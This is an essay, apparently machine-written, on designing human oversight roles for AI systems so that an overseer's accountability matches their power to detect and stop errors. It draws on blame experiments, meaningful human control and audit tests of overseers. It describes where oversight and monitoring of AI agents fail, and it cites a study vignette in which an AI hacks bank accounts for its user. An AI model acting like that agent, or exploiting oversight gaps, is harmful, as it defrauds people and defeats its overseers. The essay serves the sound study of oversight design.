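# Designing AI oversight roles so that accountability matches the power to intervene

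## Oversight roles, capacity and accountability

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch an AI system while it operates and step in when it errs. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires it for high-risk systems. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to this work. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and it usually sets the overseer's duties and workload. The developer, often a different company, builds the system and so determines much of what the overseer can see and do.

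In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By "deliberate" they mean that someone has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. They judge oversight by whether it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person who watches the screen but cannot change anything does not contribute to oversight.

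An organisation can easily make someone responsible for overseeing an AI system without giving them the means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious way for oversight to fail, because the overseer is responsible but unable to prevent harm, while others believe that a human is in control. A person's accountability should not exceed their ability and authority to control the outcome.

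### Approving, monitoring and answering requests for help

In an approval role, the system proposes an action and waits for the overseer's approval. In a monitoring role, the system acts by default and the overseer can stop it. In an on-call role, the system works alone until a condition triggers a request for the overseer's help.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from monitoring by the overseer's causal role. With an approver, the process produces no output until the approver acts, which is their account of a "human in the loop". With a monitor, or "human on the loop", the process runs to its end unless the monitor intervenes. An absent approver therefore halts the work, whereas an absent monitor lets every error through. The two arrangements are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.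 At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as one more increment.

Monitoring also varies in its timing. Someone watching a live dashboard can prevent a decision, while someone who reads the logs each week can only change how the system behaves from then on. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, dealt with this kind of periodic review. However, if the organisation holds back a day's decisions until a reviewer has looked through the batch, Baum and Laux count the review as live monitoring with a delay, because the reviewer can still act before any decision takes effect.

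The on-call role has become more important with AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal through many steps. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. If she checks each message, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she only looks at monthly patterns, she will miss things she cares about, such as a breach of confidence. They propose that she write down rules and escalation conditions beforehand, such as a threshold of uncertainty above which the agent must hand the item to her, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. She will not hear in time about an error that none of the conditions catches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats approval of every action as impossible once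 agents carry out long chains of steps. It has developers build the means for an agent to pause and request human input, and deployers choose the mix of approval, monitoring and batch review that suits the risk and reversibility of each action.

One person often holds several of these roles at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change and can override the car's choice of route, but cannot intervene in emergency braking, which happens too fast, and can only adjust its sensitivity in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's permission requests also give ordinary users a mixed role, because they want the task finished but are supposed to oversee the agent. Users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of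 oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the mechanisms they would need are virtually absent.

Baum and Laux do not consider a person who clicks "approve" all day without exercising judgement to be an overseer. They reserve the word for someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor, intervene and so substantially reduce the risk. That is a sensible standard, but organisations will go on describing people who only click "approve" as their human oversight, so a separate term for them is useful. A nominal overseer formally holds an oversight role but lacks the capacity to intervene, meaning the ability to notice an error, understand it, and stop or correct it in time.

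Gaube and colleagues divide this capacity into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers need access to the right information and must notice and correctly interpret the cues in it. To intervene, they need permission, skill and willingness, and an effective intervention with acceptable downsides must be available. Failure at any one of these points can be enough to make oversight fail. Their example of AI that looks for bleeding in head scans shows how capacity differs between roles. The radiologist can correct the report on one patient, clinical safety officers monitor the tool's performance across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend its use. It would make little sense to hold the radiologist accountable for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy that shows up only in aggregate figures.

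### Keeping responsibility within authority and ability

People use "responsible" to mean several things. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it. Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong and deserves reproach for it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who may question it and impose consequences. Legal liability is an obligation under law to compensate for a harm or suffer a penalty.

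Different kinds of responsibility have different conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that tort and strict liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Baum, Kiener and colleagues defend a kind of moral answerability that does not depend on fault. On their view, a research leader owes an explanation for what her agent did because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

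The principle of proportion has a clear statement in research on automated driving. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, work with four terms. Ability is the possession of the means or skill to perceive a situation, select an action and carry it out, and it includes resources such as time and tools. Authority is what an actor may do. Control is the actual steering of events. Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and that others assess afterwards. The terms should stand in this order:

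responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible for no larger a share of control than they have authority over, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Responsibility that exceeds authority is unfair to the person in the role, while authority that exceeds ability is dangerous for everyone who depends on that person's decisions. In the paper's extreme example of a violation, an automated system does all of the controlling while the human keeps all of the responsibility.

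Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate with the inequality. They observe that courts may split a penalty 20 to 80 after an accident, but responsibility before the event is seldom an exact number. A designer can still go through an overseer's duties one at a time and ask whether the overseer has the authority and ability to carry out each one. Other demands sometimes take priority over the rule. In one of their own car designs, the vehicle takes over in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly, yet the driver keeps the authority to override it. They knowingly accepted that inconsistency because the law of the time required it.

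The ordering limits how much responsibility overseers can bear, but it does not excuse them in general. Flemisch and colleagues add that ability and authority together sometimes create a responsibility, as when a bystander could have helped a person in danger and did not. An overseer who ignores an obvious error despite having enough time, good information and a working stop button has little ground to object to being held responsible. But overseers rarely choose how much time they have, what information they see or whether they can stop the system. Flemisch and colleagues assign those choices to the people who develop and evaluate the system, both before it runs and after an accident, so matching responsibility to capacity is a matter of design.

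### Meaningful human control

A second line of thought began with autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments asked that these weapons stay under "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people can actually direct a system and can fairly answer for what it does. Few could say what this meant in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide a theory. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may be able to influence part of the process and still lack the information or options to affect what matters morally. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

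Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was found to be sorting the pictures by whether there was snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An overseer who saw only a long run of correct answers could not detect that fault.

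Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two conditions. They must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot make responsible choices at the moment of the crash but could when he chose to drink. When responsibility is spread across several people, it's possible that none of them meets both conditions. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same gap could arise between a developer and an overseer.

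Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame after an accident. In their view, operators must check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check feasible. If an operator fails through no fault of their own, responsibility may trace back to people upstream.

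The two conditions do not fully protect overseers, though, because one well-informed person anywhere in the chain can satisfy tracing. A system might therefore pass because its designer understands it, even if the employee at the screen has neither the knowledge nor the power to do anything.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The system should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate. Humans and AI should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

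The property about commensurate responsibility applies the ordering from Flemisch and colleagues to the individual people involved. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues stress that final authority on paper does not satisfy it. Their example is a manager who has the last word on whom to hire but signs off on the AI's recommendations without any real part in the assessment. The property about links has a forward part, that people should know when they make a decision that they are responsible for it, and a backward part, that anyone who examines an outcome should be able to find the human decisions that led to it. The backward link is risky on its own because in an approval role it leads straight to the person who clicked to approve. Unless responsibility already matches ability, even a perfect record will identify the overseer without showing why they could not have done better.

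Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed these properties after structured discussion across several disciplines, and illustrated them with two scenarios, automated driving and AI-based hiring. Designers can use the properties as goals, but the proposal is not evidence that a role built this way will prevent more harm. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, has since combined ability, authority, responsibility and accountability with meaningful human control in one model.

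### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when responsibility exceeds control. A human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that deforms in a crash so that the driver does not take the force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation for soundness, at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents in nuclear power and aviation, where news coverage focused on the operators.

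Elish allows that the mechanism can arise by accident or by intention. Her account of aircraft autopilots shows how it can work. Under the certification standards, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Human factors research has found that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but certification does not cover the interaction between pilot and machine. When a handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. Elish regards this as more than ordinary scapegoating, because the structure of the system directs blame to the pilot before anyone decides to assign it.

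A nominal overseer can shield developers and deployers in much the same way. The developer can point to the instruction that a human must review every output. The deployer can point to the employee it appointed to do so and, in an approval role, to that employee's recorded consent. Both statements may be true, but they draw attention away from the choices that left the employee unable to review anything properly, such as how many cases to assign or what information to show on the screen. A company may have added the approval step in good faith, to satisfy a regulator or reassure its customers.

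Elish states several limits to the concept. Operators do make real mistakes, which the concept does not excuse, and not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was that patients reported pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the cause. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident, when the operator is visible and the engineering is still obscure. She also focuses on cultural blame, chiefly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. Case histories cannot show how common or how strong the effect is, though later experiments suggest that people blame overseers even when stepping in was not feasible.

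### An invented case: 300 account freezes a day

A lender uses an AI agent that proposes 300 freezes on customers' accounts in each eight-hour working day. One employee must approve or stop each freeze.

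## How people blame overseers who could not prevent harm

If the lender's agent freezes the wrong account and the customer cannot pay her rent, people will want to know who was at fault. The employee who approved the freeze is the easiest person to find. Psychologists study such judgements mostly with vignettes, which are short invented accounts of a harm. Each participant reads a randomly assigned version, then rates how much blame or responsibility the parties deserve. If the average ratings differ between two versions, the researchers can attribute the difference to whatever they changed.

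Many of these experiments are about cars. The driver of a partly automated car is an overseer, because they have to watch the car drive and take over when it fails.

### Drivers too distracted to take over

One online experiment tested whether people adjust blame to what an overseer was able to do. The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers and excluded twelve who failed attention checks. Each participant read about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself successfully for a long time when a dangerous situation arose. The car signalled Robyn to take over immediately, Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one of the five versions, Robyn had been paying attention. In the other four, the entertainment system or a wandering mind had distracted Robyn for seconds or minutes.

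Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware the driver, Robyn, was of the situation and how able Robyn was to take control, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were. They rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware than an attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to avoid the crash. But their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn. They rated a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, whether or not the distraction was deliberate. They rated the car about 65 points and the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than Robyn, and held neither more responsible when Robyn was less able to act.

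This conflicts with the ordering from Flemisch and colleagues, under which responsibility should not exceed ability. The experiment rules out anything close to a one-for-one adjustment of responsibility to ability, but a small adjustment remains possible. The estimate was 0.07 points of responsibility for each point of ability, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. At the top of that range, a driver rated 50 points less able would receive about 12 points less responsibility.

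Many participants explained their ratings in writing by arguing that the driver should have been supervising the car, or had chosen to use this kind of car and should have known from the manual what it required. Only a few mentioned the limits of human attention or reaction speed, and they held the driver less responsible. The researchers had not told participants how hard it is to supervise automation for long periods, which might have changed their answers.

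An earlier experiment found a similar preference for blaming the human. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2019) asked almost 5,000 people about fatal crashes in cars with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. When the backup driver wrongly took control and caused the crash, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both failed to brake for a pedestrian, people blamed the human more, even if the human was only the backup. In these stories, however, the human's failure was a mistake, so the experiment does not show how people judge someone who had no chance to brake.

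### What an override does to blame

An override is any action by which an overseer stops, reverses or replaces what the AI system does. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested whether merely having the option to override affects blame. Dinerstein (2024) describes each of their experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In the first, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars. Most wanted the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

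In one study, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in 2035 that swerved into traffic and hit another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and half that it had a manual mode the owner had chosen not to use. Participants condemned the owner more when the manual mode existed, as measured by their ratings of the owner's moral responsibility, the criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger. The same pattern appeared with a surgical robot that mistook an artery for a tumour, an AI that missed a cancer on an X-ray, and an AI that invested a widow's entire account in a company that went bankrupt hours later.

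The override reduced the organisation's liability and increased the human's blame. Participants still held the car's manufacturer more liable than the owner, and the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator in the medical and financial cases. A company that wants to limit its liability therefore has an incentive to include an override whether or not anyone can use it.

A further experiment with 454 Americans investigated the reason, this time using a case in which the self-driving car injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more inclined to see the human as a cause of the injury and to imagine what the human might have done differently. Both were associated with more blame. Participants still blamed the human when they read that the AI was less likely to err than a human driver.

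Arnestad and colleagues conclude that people assign more responsibility to someone who could in theory take control, even when that person lacks the time or ability to do so. In the car experiments, however, the owner could have driven the car from the start, which is an ordinary reason for blame. It can be fair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had time to consider, even if they could do nothing in the final second.

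Employees usually have less choice about whether to use the system, so a hospital scenario is a closer comparison. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which 780 people read about a patient who died after an AI triage system gave them too low a priority. In one experiment, a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no part in decisions once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the approval and monitoring roles, but far less responsible when the nurse had no part. The difference was more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

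The other experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

### Working with an AI instead of a colleague

An overseer's share of the blame may also depend on whether their partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made an error, such as discriminating against loan applicants or lending customers more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which member had caused the error. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

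Participants put 7 to 14 points more blame on the human when the other team member was an AI than when it was a colleague. The gap appeared whether they judged somebody else or imagined being on the team themselves. It was nearly as large for a filing error that only made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial records. People's tendency to excuse themselves was evidently too weak to make them shift the blame to the AI.

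Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, because people see an AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question it. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the two kinds of team differed, leaving most of the gap unexplained. Participants also had to divide responsibility between the AI and the human on a slider, so any they withheld from the AI went to the human and could not go to the bank or the developer. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses beforehand. The stories did not say whether the human was able to help, so the results concern people's starting assumptions more than their reaction to someone who plainly could not.

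The gap looks smaller in a survey where participants rated each party's responsibility on a separate scale from 0 to 6. In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 1,653 people in Germany about a physician who examined a scan for a tumour with advice from either an AI or a colleague. On average across correct and incorrect diagnoses, participants held the physician slightly more responsible with the AI (5.22) than with the colleague (5.02). They also held the hospital's management more responsible with the AI (3.10 compared with 2.70), and the AI's developers more responsible than the colleague's instructors (2.63 compared with 1.86). The AI itself received 1.78, about half of the colleague's rating.

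### Evidence that capacity and wrongdoing matter

According to the Path Model of Blame, which Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014, people judge unintended harm by asking whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The model predicts that people will assign less blame to someone who could not have prevented the harm.

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found some support for the model. Across two studies, 911 participants used an AI app to decide which mushrooms in photographs were safe to eat. They then imagined that a mushroom the app had called edible had poisoned a friend. In the second study, people who thought they could have recognised the error blamed themselves more. Many participants explained their ratings by citing what somebody should or could have done, such as asking an expert to check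 the mushroom.

The correlation between self-blame and the perceived chance to spot the error was only 0.17, though, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in self-blame. Self-blame correlated somewhat more strongly with how serious the poisoning seemed (0.25). These correlations cannot show that changing people's capacity to spot the error would change blame. People who already felt guilty may also have decided in hindsight that they should have noticed.

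Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, found that obligation, capacity and causal contribution reliably predicted how 199 mock jurors ranked a victim, an AI's user and the company that deployed the AI. The jurors had just answered yes-or-no questions about these factors for each party, which may have made it easier for them to take capacity into account.

Blame also depends on who did wrong. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, ran three studies with 628 people about humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This shows that people do not always single out humans. But neither party was supervising the other in these stories. An overseer's job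 adds a norm, the duty to catch the machine's errors, so every missed error can look like a violation.

The machine's role can also change who gets the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When another experiment added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and rated the user as less of a cause than before. The user was not monitoring the system, so this is only indirect evidence about overseers. Still, it shows that mentioning a developer can make people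 see the human using the system as less of a cause, which did not happen in the experiment with Robyn.

People make allowances for overseers who cannot intervene, and the clearest evidence comes from fully automated cars. In several studies, people read about crashes in cars that had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch, and they held the car or its manufacturer responsible rather than the person inside. People similarly excused the nurse who had no part in the triage decisions.

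### Mock jurors and radiologists

Medical malpractice research has tested which facts can change how people judge a human who worked with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

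When an AI is right, the human who disagreed with it looks worse than if there had been no AI. In the brain case, where a radiologist missed bleeding, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% did when the AI had found it.

Participants who were told the AI's error rates were less likely to side with the patient. Among those who read that the AI had missed the bleeding, half sided with the patient, but only a third did when they also learned its false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that are abnormal. Bernstein says people who knew about the AI's errors were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. He suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

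The team's next experiment kept the AI's correct warning and the radiologist's error the same and changed only how the radiologist had worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 participants who read about a single look (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about two looks (53%).

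That is a large improvement for a radiologist who made the same mistake, although more than half still found fault. The experiment does not separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming a view before seeing the AI's. A second reading also takes time, so an organisation cannot simply add it to a full day's work.

The experiments show that people respond to evidence about the machine's reliability and the human's effort. But the radiologists in these stories were qualified and had the scan in front of them, so the results do not show that people would excuse an overseer who had no time to look.

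Overriding the AI also carries a risk. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed how 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judged a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice about the dose.

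American participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that other careful doctors could clearly have made the same decision. They gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted an AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. Part of that gap reflects the dose, since the doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care. But either dose scored about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice, and a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with support and 4.74 against. The corresponding gaps among German laypeople were smaller, at 0.3 and under 0.1.

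An overseer who knows this has a reason to agree with the machine. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists already face this incentive, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

When people cannot blame an AI system, they sometimes shift part of the blame to its user or to the victim, rather than to the company that deployed it. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, about 36% of mock jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and had to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Real courts may divide fault differently, but a deployer's employee could plausibly end up in the user's position.

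### How responsible overseers feel

Overseers also judge themselves, and they may be no better than outsiders at matching that judgement to what they could have done. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one.

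In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their moral responsibility. Those with a single option felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash than everyone else. People with two, four and six options did not differ. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants considered the developer. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI system either, although the detailed tests found a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

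None of the available actions could have saved the drone in that last video, so participants with two options had no more power to prevent the crash than those with one. They still felt more responsible than those with one option, probably because the option they didn't choose looked as if it might have worked. Participants with one option could reject it, but across all groups, participants rejected every action in only 44 of 2,800 decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this result by offering overseers pseudo-choices.

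The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone crashed. They also had no employer in the story, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have assigned some of the responsibility to one. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on overseers to report that their role is unworkable. Someone who feels responsible for a crash may conclude that they should have chosen better without asking whether any choice could have helped.

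### Do people really ignore inability?

Of these results, the experiment with Robyn most strongly suggests that the public ignores what an overseer could do, but it does not prove this, because everything that made Robyn less able to act also looked like a failure to do the job. Participants may have blamed Robyn less for being unable to react in time and more for not watching, and these two effects would partly cancel out. The statistical analysis tried to separate distraction from ability, but the experiment included no driver who was attentive yet clearly unable to prevent the harm.

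Participants assigned equal blame for a wandering mind and for playing with the entertainment system, which counts somewhat against this explanation because a wandering mind is hard to regard as misconduct. However, participants gave similar arguments in both cases, and the researchers were not sure that participants had properly taken the difference into account.

A fairer test would describe an attentive employee and vary only how many seconds the employer allowed for each decision, but none of the results above comes from such a test. If blame stayed the same as the time fell to zero, the claim that people ignore inability would be much more convincing.

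The stories about car owners may also overstate the blame that employees would face. An owner chooses to buy the car and switch on the automation, and several participants in Robyn's case mentioned that choice. The lender's employee did not decide that one person should check 300 freezes a day. But the nurse in the triage experiments was also an employee, and participants did not reduce the nurse's blame to account for the failures of the IT staff and the board.

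People seem to notice when an overseer has no control, but not when the control is useless. They excuse the passenger in a car without a steering wheel and the nurse who has no part in the decision. They make little or no allowance for a driver who has a wheel but cannot use it in time, or for a nurse who can intervene in a badly designed system. The drone overseers judged themselves in much the same way. Because this pattern comes from comparing experiments with different tasks and rating scales, it is a hypothesis worth acting on rather than an established fact. The triage experiment in particular fits the pattern imperfectly, because a system that fails the tracking and tracing conditions can still leave the nurse enough time to step in.

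Participants were also judging hypothetical cases. They read a few paragraphs and answered alone, usually online, and nothing depended on their answers. A real jury hears experts from both sides and debates the evidence, which might make it clearer that an overseer could not have prevented the harm. The public often sees only a headline and a name after a real accident, which might make this less clear. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

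### What a designer may assume

A designer should assume that an override or approval button will increase the blame its holder receives when the system fails, whether or not it helps prevent the failure. The decision to include the button should take this added blame into account. If the overseer can use the button to prevent harm, it may well be worth including. If not, removing it would be fairer to the overseer and would probably leave more of the blame with the organisation, which would also have to admit that nobody is checking the individual decisions.

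Having the overseer monitor decisions instead of approving them is unlikely to do much to protect the overseer from blame. Participants in the triage experiment held the nurse about equally responsible in both roles, even though an approver is prompted each time and a monitor has to notice problems unprompted.

Outsiders may not realize that the overseer had too little time or information, so someone has to tell them in specific terms. The radiology experiments suggest that specific information can make a substantial difference, as the AI's error rate and the radiologist's second reading did. It is unknown whether "she had a minute and a half for each case" would work equally well, so an explanation after the harm is a poor substitute for giving the overseer enough time beforehand.

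Nobody can predict from these experiments how much blame a particular overseer will get, because a shift of 10 points on a slider has no fixed equivalent in complaints, disciplinary action or damages. Participants often held manufacturers, hospitals and developers responsible as well, sometimes more than the human operator, so the experiments give the organisation no reason to think the overseer will take all the blame. After a wrongful freeze, the lender should expect customers to blame both the company and the employee, even if the employee never had a realistic chance to catch the error.

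## Testing whether an overseer can detect errors and stop them

Before anyone takes the job, the lender can test whether its employee would have a realistic chance of catching a wrongful freeze. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how an auditor might turn Article 14 of the AI Act into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, and has a stop button. A checklist is quick to complete. A slower test measures whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set period.

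Langer and colleagues think a checklist is efficient but may certify oversight that doesn't work. A trial gives real evidence, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not apply to another workplace. They suggest adding a trial when the checklist leaves doubt. If a role can cause people serious harm, it makes sense to start with the checklist, because a single "no" can be enough to show that the oversight is inadequate, and to run a trial whenever the role passes.

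### Four conditions and their pass marks

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means they know enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. Self-control means they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out, which they can't do if they are exhausted or if their job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

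On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. A deployer that tests for them is therefore testing both whether the overseer will prevent harm and whether it would be fair to hold the overseer responsible for failing to. An overseer who has all three but doesn't care about the risk is responsible but ineffective.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a commentary that lists time to assess the system's outputs as a separate requirement, alongside knowledge of the system, authority to challenge its outputs and the practical ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues instead treat time pressure as something that can undermine both epistemic access and causal power. Time is easy to measure and often decisive, so it deserves a separate test.

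Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" because the answer varies with the setting. A deployer therefore has to choose its own pass marks, preferably before seeing any results. The pass marks below are examples of what the lender might choose, not research findings.

| Condition | Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does refusing a freeze keep the account open? | Refuse 100 freezes of dummy accounts from the employee's own screen | All 100 accounts stay open |
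| Epistemic access | Can the employee tell a wrongful freeze from a sound one? | Mix known errors into ordinary cases | The trial shows a catch rate of at least 80%, and the employee refuses no more than 5% of sound freezes |
| Self-control | Does the employee stay alert all day? | Repeat the trial in the last two hours of the shift | The same pass marks hold |
| Fitting intentions | Does anything reward the employee for approving? | Read the pay rules, targets and procedures, and interview people who have done similar work | No target depends on the number of approvals, and refusing takes no more paperwork than approving |

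Nobody can measure an overseer's intentions directly, but a deployer can check whether the overseer has reasons to approve the AI's output. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also oversee the fairness of the AI that ranks them. They add that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit when the output is approved. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but could make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

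### Why a pseudo-choice fails

A pseudo-choice is an option that only seems to let the overseer influence the system. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces where the overseer's actions are ignored by default. An overseer in such a role lacks causal power, even if they know exactly what is going wrong. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-choices from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. An employee who could refuse a freeze but would get into trouble for it has a real choice. The lender should fix the bad incentive in that case.

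Pseudo-choices can be hard to spot from a description of the role, because an auditor could truthfully record that the employee has a stop button even if refusing a freeze doesn't keep the account open. For example, when the employee refuses a freeze, the lender's software might place a "precautionary hold" on the account, so the customer still can't pay her rent. Or the agent might propose the same freeze again an hour later and a colleague might approve it.

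To find these faults, the lender can run the same test case twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and compare what the customer can do with the account the next morning. If nothing differs, the employee's decision has no effect. Asking the employee whether the decision matters is a poor substitute, since people in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues felt responsible for choosing between actions that all led to a crash.

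### A time budget

An override helps only if it takes effect before the harm does. The time an overseer needs has five parts, which together must fit into the time available:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(respond) ≤ t(harm)

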